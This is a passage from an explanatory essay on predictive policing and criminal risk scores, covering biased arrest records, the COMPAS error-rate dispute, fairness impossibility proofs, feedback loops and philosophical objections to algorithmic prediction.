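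*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) sorts the standard methods for removing bias by when engineers apply them. Preprocessing changes the data before training, for example by giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled streets. Inprocessing changes the training, often by penalising the model for differences between groups. Postprocessing adjusts the trained model's scores or thresholds. These methods normally keep the target variable fixed, so choosing a better target is a separate task.

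### Records that show where police looked

Researchers can find out how far police records misstate crime only by comparing them with a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Most offences have no such measure at the neighbourhood level. Drug use is an exception, because the US government collects data on it through a large health survey.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) combined national survey answers on drug use with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's make-up, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The estimate is rough because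 it applies national survey answers to one city and assumes that people use drugs near home, but those errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

The simplest way to try to remove bias is to delete the feature suspected of causing it. PredPol, a company that sold place-based prediction software, left out race, which it said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", according to The Markup (2021). Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police at black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal, because location acted as a proxy for race. Durham removed a postcode feature from HART to address the same problem, but this dealt with only one feature.

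A more ambitious repair is to correct the records themselves, which requires knowing what is missing. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares each area's records with those of similar areas and picks out the ones that look odd. According to the paper, an odd pattern does not show how much crime is missing, so an auditor can learn that a district's figures look wrong but not what the right figures are.

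The developers of a recent place-based model for Chicago, which no police force has deployed, warned that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls can reliably erase" the biases in crime logs (quoted in Ziosi and Pruss, *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, 2024). They still found the model useful for auditing the police. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, while arrests in poor areas fell without a matching fall in crime. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people in and around Chicago about this finding. Some wanted to distribute patrols more fairly, and others took it as a reason to reject prediction tools.

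### When an arrest stands in for a crime

A model trained on perfect records of every arrest would still predict arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data record many reoffenders as people who did not reoffend.

The difference between arrest and reoffending matters most when police catch one group more often than another. In an invented example, half the people in each of two groups reoffend within two years. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, so the recorded rates are 40% and 25%. A model that scored everyone in the first group at 40% and everyone in the second at 25% would be perfectly calibrated for arrest and would pass a calibration audit. It would also rate the first group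 as far more dangerous than the second, although both reoffend at the same rate.

The standard repair is to have the system predict something closer to the harm that officials care about, such as convictions. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (Hung and Yen, 2023) recommends separating arrests from convictions wherever possible, which would stop an arrest from counting against someone who was acquitted. But nearly every conviction begins with an arrest, so this repair removes some innocent people from the data and adds almost nobody whom the police missed.

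Crimes that rarely escape notice make better prediction targets. Chicago's list predicted involvement in shootings, which are much harder to overlook than drug sales. The scores were still very unequal. Hung and Yen cite reports that 85% of the people with the highest scores were black men, who made up about 15% of the city's population in 2017. They also note that black men were about 72% of its homicide victims that year. Some of the disparity in scores therefore probably reflected a real difference in risk, which no choice of target would remove, and some may have come from the arrest records that the model used as features. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much came from each.

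Buyl and De Bie argue that if arrest is a biased measure of crime, then any count of a tool's mistakes is biased too. A "false positive" may be a person who did reoffend but was never caught.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The best-known argument about error rates concerns the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with court and jail records. It counted defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more out of 10, and as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

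| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Not rearrested, but flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| Rearrested, but not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the second and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

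Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row. Roughly six in ten flagged people of either race were rearrested, so a flag meant about the same thing for both. Other researchers defended the tool with the closely related argument that its scores were calibrated for both races.

The racial gap in false flags that ProPublica measured persists at a higher threshold. Some critics thought ProPublica had set its threshold too low by counting medium scores as flags, but when it counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Criminal records don't fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that among people not rearrested, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

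The high-risk label also overstated the danger from women. Of the people given that label, 47.5% of the women were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. This fault was simpler and had a ready fix. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes ProPublica and Northpointe as holding different principles. ProPublica's measure fits the idea that people who turn out to behave the same way should have been treated the same way, while Northpointe's fits the idea that people who are equally likely to reoffend should be treated the same way. Both principles sound fair, so it is natural to want a tool that satisfies both.

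### Why both measures can't be equal

Several researchers proved at about the same time that this hope generally fails. Chouldechova's version needs only a short piece of arithmetic, with four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of the group that police rearrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag.
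- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool flagged anyway.

In a group of N people, police rearrest N × p, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who were not rearrested gives

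FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who will be rearrested (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group the base rate is 50%, so the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will be rearrested and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not, or 40%. In the second group the base rate is 30%, so it correctly flags 180 of 300 and wrongly flags 120 of the remaining 700, or about 17%. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, someone who will not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

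The same formula splits the gap in the COMPAS figures, where the black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one, into three factors. The difference in base rates (51% against 39%) contributes a factor of 1.63, and the lower miss rate among black defendants contributes 1.38. Flags on black defendants were slightly more reliable, which reduces the gap by multiplying the ratio by 0.85. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the unequal base rates and does not require anything hidden in the software.

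Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They required calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can approximately hold only if one of those situations approximately holds. The proof applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's instinctive estimates.

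A court still has to choose which inequality to accept, and Chouldechova sets out the options. It could keep flags equally reliable and equalise false positive rates, but in the Broward data the tool would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. Or it could equalise both kinds of error and let flags be more reliable for one group than the other. If the false positive rate were 25% and the miss rate 40% in both invented groups, 71% of the flagged people in the first group would be rearrested and 51% in the second. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best option, and a court could come close to it by using a different threshold for each race. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an official who knows the same score means different things for different races has a reason to start reading it differently by race. Green adds that American antidiscrimination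 law would generally forbid such methods.

The proofs are sound, but the base rates used in them are arrest rates. If police in Broward County caught white reoffenders less often than Black reoffenders, the real gap in reoffending would be smaller than the recorded gap between 51% and 39%, and the conflict between the measures would be smaller too. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody has records of uncaught crime.

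### Predictions that produce their own evidence

An audit measures a tool at one moment, and a tool that passes can later become unfair through a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac simulated such a loop for Oakland, using the algorithm to choose where to send extra police on each day of 2011. They assumed that those officers would find 20% more crime in the squares they visited, and added this extra crime to the records for the next day's forecast. The algorithm predicted with growing confidence that crime was concentrated in the squares it had already chosen, although the underlying crime had not changed. Because the result depends on the assumed 20%, the simulation shows how a loop would run but doesn't measure how fast one runs in a real city.

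Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods to analyse it mathematically. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

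Suppose the officer finds crime on 60% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 50% of visits to the second. A proportionate split of patrols would be about 55 to 45. But in the urn model, each find adds a ball for that neighbourhood, which makes the next visit there more likely, and in the long run nearly every visit goes to the first neighbourhood. If the two neighbourhoods have identical crime rates, the split settles at a level determined by chance in the early visits.

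The problem comes from giving every discovery the same weight, however likely the visit was. Ensign and colleagues' repair gives a discovery less weight when the department was already likely to send an officer there. The urn then settles near 55 to 45, and a department can apply the correction to the inputs of existing software without access to its inner workings. The repair requires a record of how likely each patrol was, which is simple with an urn but harder when officers wander, answer calls and follow hunches.

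Predictions about individuals can also create feedback loops. Ensign and colleagues expect the problem in reoffending scores, because courts learn the outcome only for people they release. A court that jails everyone above some score never finds out how many of them would not have reoffended. Scoring people on their arrests can create a loop too. In any system that did so, each of the 16 arrests of Robert Jones's son in Pasco County would have made him look more dangerous.

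One response is to test for feedback loops before launch. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates a system and its surroundings many times under different assumptions, then ranks which design choices do most to make the system unfair over time. Predictive policing is one of its three test cases. A department can use such a simulation to identify what to monitor, provided the designers have included the right assumptions.

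### Baltimore: fairer at first, quicker to drift

Police chose where to patrol before any software existed, so it makes sense to compare predictive policing with the older method, hot spots policing, which sends officers to wherever recorded crime has been densest. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared hot spots policing with PredPol's algorithm on Baltimore's crime records, over 300 simulated days starting in January 2019. It modeled the hot spots method with two density maps, one built from the last month of crime and one from a longer record of a year or more.

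The simulation covered eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the public reported crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. In the settings with public reports, the public reported 40% of crimes.

On average over the period, PredPol did better. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, meaning that officers detected the largest share of crimes. It had the smallest gap in police numbers between black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, and the smallest gap in police numbers relative to crime in six. It also spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six.

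But PredPol's spread across neighbourhoods became less even over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tested all three for a few months would probably choose PredPol and might regret it later, though 300 days is too short to show whether PredPol would fall behind permanently.

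The direction of the bias also depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols drifted towards black neighbourhoods, as the Oakland study would suggest. They drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when the data covered all crimes. A debiasing rule that assumed the software would always over-police black areas could therefore have increased the bias in the all-crimes case.

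The simulation assumes that the city's crime database is a complete list of crimes, that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate, and that patrols don't deter anyone. A real feedback loop could be weaker or stronger than the simulated one.

### Do victims' reports break the loop?

Defenders of place-based prediction reply that the feedback-loop studies use the wrong data. Lum and Isaac used drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. PredPol didn't predict drug crime, and most such systems rely on burglaries, car thefts and robberies that victims report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses, and about 6% from police on the scene. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol car was nearby, so where police patrol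 has much less effect on the data.

Using victims' reports weakens the feedback loop in theory, but the reports have biases of their own. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights statistics group HRDAG, Lum says that reports vary with how willing people are to call, just as arrests vary with where police go. *Improving the Fairness* describes how police in Kensington tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate.

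Semsar and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá in which researchers generated artificial crimes, then deleted some in each district based on how often victims there report crimes. Two different prediction models both placed fewer hotspots in low-reporting districts, whatever the actual level of crime. Residents of those districts would get too little protection, unlike those in Oakland, who would get too much police attention. Changing the data source therefore replaces one error with another. The second may well be more tolerable, but it falls on people who already had reasons not to call the police.

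Victims' reports are much less useful for removing bias from scores about named people, because a victim can report a burglary without knowing who did it. A suspect's name usually enters the file only when police identify somebody, so the scores still reflect police choices about whom to look for.

The best field evidence on this question comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, drew the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts used reported crimes to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

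Over 510 test days, the racial make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Inside the boxes marked for patrol, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. In one division, the rate was 8.5% on algorithm days and 14.9% on analyst days.

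This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either was fair, because arrests under both could be equally biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design is also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the method switched from day to day and analysts could use anything police had recorded on an algorithm day the next morning. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of system, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department used arrests or personal information instead.

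### The best case

Suppose all the repairs work. A police force has a tool that predicts serious violence, with complete records and a target that captures the crime itself. A correction like Ensign and colleagues' stops the feedback loop. The groups in the city happen to have the same base rate, 30%, so the tool can be calibrated and also have equal error rates across them. It is about as reliable as COMPAS, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

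For every 1,000 people in each group, the tool flags 300, of whom 180 will go on to commit the predicted crime and 120 will not. Because these rates are the same for every group, an auditor checking for bias would find none. Equalising error rates spreads the false positives evenly across groups, but only better prediction reduces their number. Error rates can even be equalised by adding false positives. Broward County could have closed the gap that ProPublica found by flagging about 318 more white defendants who were never rearrested, but this would not have helped any black defendant.

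The forecast is right about the other 180, but they too would face the consequences of being flagged before they had done what it predicts. Those consequences depend on the agency. Chouldechova notes that some courts use scores to decide who gets extra support, so a false positive there is a person who gets help without needing it. In Pasco County, deputies would have come to flagged people's homes.

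Chouldechova concludes that negative headlines are no reason to abandon data-driven tools, and that the task is to remove bias from them in the particular setting where officials use them. Green wants reformers to also consider the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm that follows for people it goes against. A police force could follow both recommendations and still have to decide whether to act on the 300 names, knowing that 120 of them are wrong but not which ones.

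## What objections remain if a system treats groups equally?

The argument that an unbiased system still needs a justification is short:

1. Debiasing equalises how a system treats different groups.
2. An act can wrong people even when officials do it to every group alike.
3. So equal treatment of groups leaves open whether using the system is permissible.

Assuming that a predictive policing system treats groups equally is generous to debiasing, because no tool can equalise every measure of fairness at once when base rates differ. Even under that assumption, equal treatment doesn't show that the system is justified. Suppose a city jailed 1% of its residents every year by lottery, drawing names so that every racial group lost exactly 1%. An auditor would find no disparity between racial groups, but the city would still be jailing people for nothing. Equality therefore isn't enough to make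 an act right, and removing bias from predictive policing doesn't settle whether the system should exist.

Equal treatment of groups leaves open whether a predictive policing system should exist, but that does not show that it shouldn't. Police who breath-test every driver at a checkpoint also treat all groups alike, which leaves open whether they may do it. Many people who consider that question approve of the checkpoint. Anyone who thinks a scoring system should not exist also needs to identify a wrong in the system and show that its benefits don't, or couldn't, outweigh that wrong.

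This argument is worth stating, even though it may seem obvious, because most public debate about risk scores has treated bias as the main objection to them.

### How bias became the main question

In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum made three complaints about the focus on bias. First, bias has social causes, and treating it as a computing problem hides them. Second, fixing it can do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour, engineers can add more of their faces to the data, but this also makes the system better at watching them. Third, and most urgently, they argued that the hunt for fairness draws attention away from another question: "Should we be building these systems at all?" They suspected that this suits the companies selling the systems, which can admit to bias and present each reduction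 as a victory while everyone assumes the system will exist.

The facial recognition example relies on part of the conclusion it is meant to support. Better accuracy makes things worse only if the surveillance was already unjustified, and someone who approves of the surveillance will welcome the improvement. The complaint about attention doesn't depend on that assumption, but it is a claim about how people would have behaved if they had worried less about bias, which nobody can observe.

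The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who came to a similar view, describes co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning as an exercise in disillusionment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that ProPublica had investigated COMPAS and found no racial disparity, then asks whether it would be just for courts to use the system.

Treating groups equally would remove the complaint that courts treat some defendants worse than others. But a court can still deny a defendant something the state owes to anyone, even if it treats everyone the same. Narayanan's main example is detention before trial on grounds of risk, which locks people up for what they might do. Critics say that this fails to respect them as responsible agents, and some add that judging a person by how similar people behaved wrongs that person. Scores that are hard to understand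 or challenge are another example. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose COMPAS questionnaire contained a mistake, would have had just as much trouble contesting the mistake if the software had made errors equally often for every race.

Other objections concern the system as a whole. Imprisonment also burdens families and neighbourhoods, and a new risk score may let officials put off deeper reform of a bail system that doesn't work. Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups have come to dominate the discussion, and that detention for predicted crime deserves a debate of its own. He does not say whether such detention is unjust.

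He calls it a category error to treat fairness as a property of the tool, because he thinks it belongs to the whole arrangement of tool, officials and rules, and the tool's statistics alone reveal little about it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, release increased more for white defendants than for black defendants, although the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, black and white defendants saw similar increases, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An audit of the scores could not have predicted the statewide gap, since it depended on which judges changed their habits.

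Narayanan gives several reasons why the debate came to focus on bias. The bias question gave computer scientists a clean problem they could solve without studying courts or police forces, and gave legal scholars new puzzles under established discrimination law. Most people also react more strongly to discrimination than to a missing right of appeal, which made ProPublica's figures powerful whatever statisticians said afterwards. Campaigners found that a biased algorithm could make old inequalities newsworthy again, and that presenting redistribution as a technical correction seemed to avoid a political fight. Companies found bias audits much less threatening than demands for systemic reform.

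Narayanan also credits the movement with some changes. Facebook changed its ad targeting, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased tool for screening job applicants, and Durham's police altered HART after complaints about how it treated poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure. But he judges the movement only minimally effective against the harms of automated decisions overall, partly because agencies have been much more willing to fix a disparity than to pay for proper appeals. He says the stronger charge, that small fixes prevent large reforms, is hard to test.

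### Unequal burdens from an accurate forecast

Some objections about groups remain even when the data are sound. One of these, the unequal burdens argument, began as an objection to racial profiling. Its supporters say profiling would be unfair even if it found offenders efficiently, because innocent members of one group would bear the burden of everyone's security. Place-based prediction can create the same unequal burden without using race.

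Suppose police have 400 patrol hours to divide between two neighbourhoods of equal size, and an accurate forecast puts three quarters of the crime in the first. They spend 300 hours there and 100 in the second. Officers in both places are equally careful, and stop one innocent person for every ten hours on patrol. That makes 30 wrongful stops in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. If the first is mostly black and the second mostly white, innocent black residents are stopped about three times as often as innocent white residents, although nobody involved is prejudiced and the forecast is right. The racial version of this objection would not apply in a city where black and white neighbourhoods had the same crime rate.

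The obvious reply is that safer streets make up for the burden. In 2004, Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser defended racial profiling in principle, arguing that an unequal burden isn't undue if the group that bears it is better off overall. Black Americans do suffer far more from serious crime. In 2015 they were about 13% of the population and 52% of the homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded. If patrols in the first neighbourhood prevent burglaries and shootings there, its residents get most of the benefit.

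One remaining objection is that residents may not consent to policing meant to benefit them. The philosopher Jonathan Parry imagines a man sawing through a lift cable to kill the passenger. A passer-by could save the passenger by shooting the man, but the passenger is a committed pacifist and refuses to be saved this way. Parry argues that the passer-by can't then justify the shooting by saying it saves the passenger, because people have authority over what others do on their behalf. On this view, if residents have good reason to refuse extra patrols, police can't count the benefits to those residents in the patrols' favour.

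When some residents refuse patrols, the benefit to the others still counts. Parry accepts that if four of five passengers refuse, the passer-by may still shoot for the sake of the fifth. But refusals matter more when the rescue endangers bystanders, as patrols do. If patrols would spare 40 households a burglary but 30 of those households have refused them, police may weigh only the other ten prevented burglaries against the 30 wrongful stops.

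A resident's refusal of police protection would carry no authority if it were based on an officer's race. Better reasons for refusing include a record of police mistreatment and a parent's duty to protect a son whom officers are more likely to hurt. The philosopher Tommie Shelby adds that people whom society has denied a fair share of its benefits owe its laws less deference.

In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they did then. The poll was about police presence in general, and a national average can hide neighbourhoods that feel very differently. But even if a benefit counts only for people who accept it, on these figures most of the benefit of predictive patrols would still count. The consent argument is therefore strongest as a reason to ask residents first. Their agreement would do less to justify person-based prediction,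 because a neighbourhood that welcomes patrols can't consent on behalf of the person officers visit at home.

### Would the evidence hold without past injustice?

Another objection concerns why the data predict crime. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two ways of sending out patrols. One uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is more common, and both expose innocent residents there to more mistakes. Yet many people find the forecast less fair. Loi and colleagues point out that equalising the two systems' false positive rates, by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, would not remove that intuition, so something other than error rates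 must explain it.

One objection is that the forecast works only because of structural injustice, meaning social processes that systematically hold some groups back. Officials and lenders once refused mortgages in black districts, a practice called redlining. Segregation, poor schools, scarce jobs, concentrated poverty and crime followed. Old crime records predict new crime in those districts partly because of this history. A camera, by contrast, would still record a robbery in a society without structural injustice.

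To apply the test, one identifies what makes a piece of evidence informative and checks whether an injustice is part of it. The evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without that injustice. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass, because crowds and distraction would help thieves in any society. A run of break-ins on one block over several nights also passes. The kind of long-standing neighbourhood crime pattern that PredPol uses does not.

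COMPAS also does badly on this test, because some of what it measures reflects disadvantage. A criminal record is harder to judge. It fails the test if people reoffend because they still face the same unjust pressures, and discriminatory policing may also have distorted it. Loi and colleagues suggest that a risk tool could pass if it used only facts about the case, such as credible threats made during the offence.

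A natural objection is that nobody can know what would predict crime in a just society. Loi and colleagues reply that people routinely make reasonable judgements about other imaginary situations. Eyewitnesses would surely still be useful in a just society, and a postcode would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. Other features are harder to judge. Age, previous violence and unemployment might each keep only some of their predictive power, and a pass-or-fail test has no good way to handle that. A score that combines dozens of such features would be harder still to judge.

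Failing the test doesn't rule a system out. Loi and colleagues call for more caution when officials use such evidence to punish or restrict people, but they treat the failure as a reason to use the evidence to help. If injustice explains why a street has more crime, the city has a stronger reason to pay for better lighting or community mediation there. Chicago's police used the same score for both purposes. On this view, their offers of services would have been defensible, but the harsher charges that could follow a visit would have been much harder to defend.

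### When equal scores hide unequal cases

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) challenge step 1 of the argument, that a debiased system treats groups equally in the sense that matters. They start from an old principle of justice, that officials should treat like cases alike. A prediction system's scores determine which cases count as alike, and they reflect only information that helps prediction, so giving people with the same score the same treatment may only appear to follow the principle.

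Their worked example is mortgage lending, and they mention criminal risk scores only in passing. A single mother has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple lives in a once-redlined district with underfunded schools. Another applicant has had no comparable disadvantage. The lender's system correctly rates them all as the same credit risk and refuses them. Injustice has affected the facts in the first two applications and those applicants' real chances of repaying, but the system has no information about that. Leaving race out of the data makes the problem worse, because the lender then cannot see how much race has mattered.

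Two defendants might each receive a risk score of 24%, one after years of insecure work and frequent police stops, the other after a comfortable upbringing and two drunken fights. Calibration does not distinguish them, because about 24% of people like each of them will be rearrested. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would say that a judge who treats the two identically is not treating like cases alike.

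Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that officials should be cautious, but do not call for a ban. They consider an official negligent for deciding how to treat someone purely on the basis of an algorithm's output, even if the decision turns out to be right. They say officials should consider what other options exist, how much the person stands to lose, and whether their own judgement is biased. Officials who can't tell how far injustice has disadvantaged someone should give that person the benefit of the doubt while they find out more. Critics may worry that so much deliberation would bring decisions to a halt. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach answer that injustice on a massive scale is worse than slowness, and that officials can act while remaining ready to change their minds.

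This advice suits lending better than bail, because a bank that gives someone the benefit of the doubt risks its own money, while a judge who does so puts at risk whoever the defendant might hurt, often a relative or neighbour who has lived with the same disadvantages. That is no objection to leniency where the score would only trigger extra supervision, or where the charge is minor. But for serious violence, the injustice the defendant has suffered can be a reason for leniency while the danger to other people is a reason against it, and the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which matters more.

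### Could a net benefit settle the matter?

Defenders of these systems can accept much of this and still have a strong reply. If errors are balanced across groups, crime falls, and the communities with the most patrols and the most people on the list also gain the most safety, it is hard to see what complaint those communities have left.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposes in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that a policy raises a concern about racial equity if its total harm to a minority group exceeds its total benefit to that group. This test doesn't require error rates to be equal across groups. Huq thinks false positive rates are the wrong thing to measure, because an official can't know in advance which of the people flagged are false positives, and because jailing someone who would have reoffended also harms their children and neighbourhood.

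One rule for choosing a threshold is that officials should act on a score only if the harm they expect to prevent is at least as great as the harm they cause. In an invented example, preventing the crime avoids 10 units of harm and detaining someone causes 2, so detention breaks even at a risk of 20%. Officials would detain a defendant with a score of 24%. But if detention in that defendant's community also does 1 unit of harm to families and neighbours, the total harm is 3 and the break-even point rises to 30%, so the same defendant should go home.

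Huq believes that this wider damage is greater in black communities and matters most for less serious crimes, where it is large compared with the harm prevented. For those crimes he would set a higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones, though he expects American constitutional law to be an obstacle. For murder or armed robbery, the wider damage is comparatively small, and he thinks a single threshold is enough. He relies on the fact that most crime happens within racial groups, so a group that bears the burden of prevention also receives most of the benefit.

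A system that passed Huq's test would answer much of the unequal burdens argument, at least where residents welcomed it. It would also weaken the other two objections. Loi and colleagues and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask for caution, and evidence that the people at risk of injustice are better off is a good reason to relax it. Refusing to use the tool also has drawbacks, since a judge without a score still has to guess who will reoffend. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson lists rejecting algorithms altogether among the responses to racial disparity that she considers superficial at best and counterproductive at worst.

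It is hard to show that any real system passes. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes used in its daily forecasts, which moved some of the boxes that officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places officers had been sent to with similar places they would have been sent to without the change.

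Patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding area. Each district received 24 boxes a shift, so this is roughly three crimes per district every six weeks. Patrols also widened racial gaps in arrests. The gap for serious violence widened because arrests of white people fell, while for traffic incidents there were signs that arrests of black people rose. The traffic arrests are a harm of the kind Huq has in mind. The change in arrests for violence is harder to count as a harm, because a gap can widen without anyone in the worse-off group losing anything. Jabri's results don't show whether black residents gained more than they lost, because that depends on who the prevented crimes would have hurt and how much an arrest harms the person arrested.

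Few agencies have tried to estimate the harm that coercion does. Huq notes that risk tools estimate the benefits of coercion and ignore its harms, and he suspects that police and courts already use too much of it. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that measured the harm of jail by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson conclude no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Other ways of measuring the harm might give a different answer. A home visit or a text message about a court date would do far less harm, so a tool that cannot justify jailing people might easily justify offering them help.

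Even a proven net benefit would go to a group as a whole, not necessarily to each person in it. Huq acknowledges that when a tool produces many false positives, people who would never have reoffended bear more of the burden of keeping everyone safe. He accepts that this may matter morally, but doubts that it is a matter of racial equity. For one of the 120 people wrongly flagged in every 1,000, a safer neighbourhood might be reason enough to put up with a visit from an officer, but it is much less clear that it would be reason enough to accept a month in jail.

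## Does it wrong a person to judge them by how similar people behaved?

The 120 people in every 1,000 whom a tool wrongly flags have an obvious complaint. Some philosophers and judges think the 180 it flags correctly also have a complaint about how officials reached the judgement, whether or not the forecast comes true.

Jorgensen points out that cleaning the data doesn't answer this objection. Even with perfect records and balanced errors, a court would still infer that a man has a 24% chance of rearrest because police rearrested 24% of people with the same features in the past. If the right to be treated as an individual forbids that inference, no repair can make a risk score acceptable.

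An American appeals court once refused to let a sentence rest on an inference from how similar people had behaved. Charles Shonubi's conviction covered eight heroin-smuggling trips, but the trial court knew only how much he was carrying when officers caught him, so it multiplied that amount by eight to work out his sentence. After he appealed, prosecutors estimated the total from the average amounts seized from other smugglers at the same airport. That estimate may well have been close, but in 1997 Judge Newman sent the case back for resentencing a second time because the figures "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

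### What the right might protect

Risk scores can be more tailored to the individual than sentencing rules are. COMPAS can use up to 137 facts about a defendant, whereas a sentencing rule might give every second-time burglar the same term. So the most obvious objection to judging people by how similar people behaved, that they have a right to treatment tailored to them, can't be what is wrong with risk scores. Tailoring can also leave people worse off, since a judge who learns more about a burglar may find reasons for a longer sentence.

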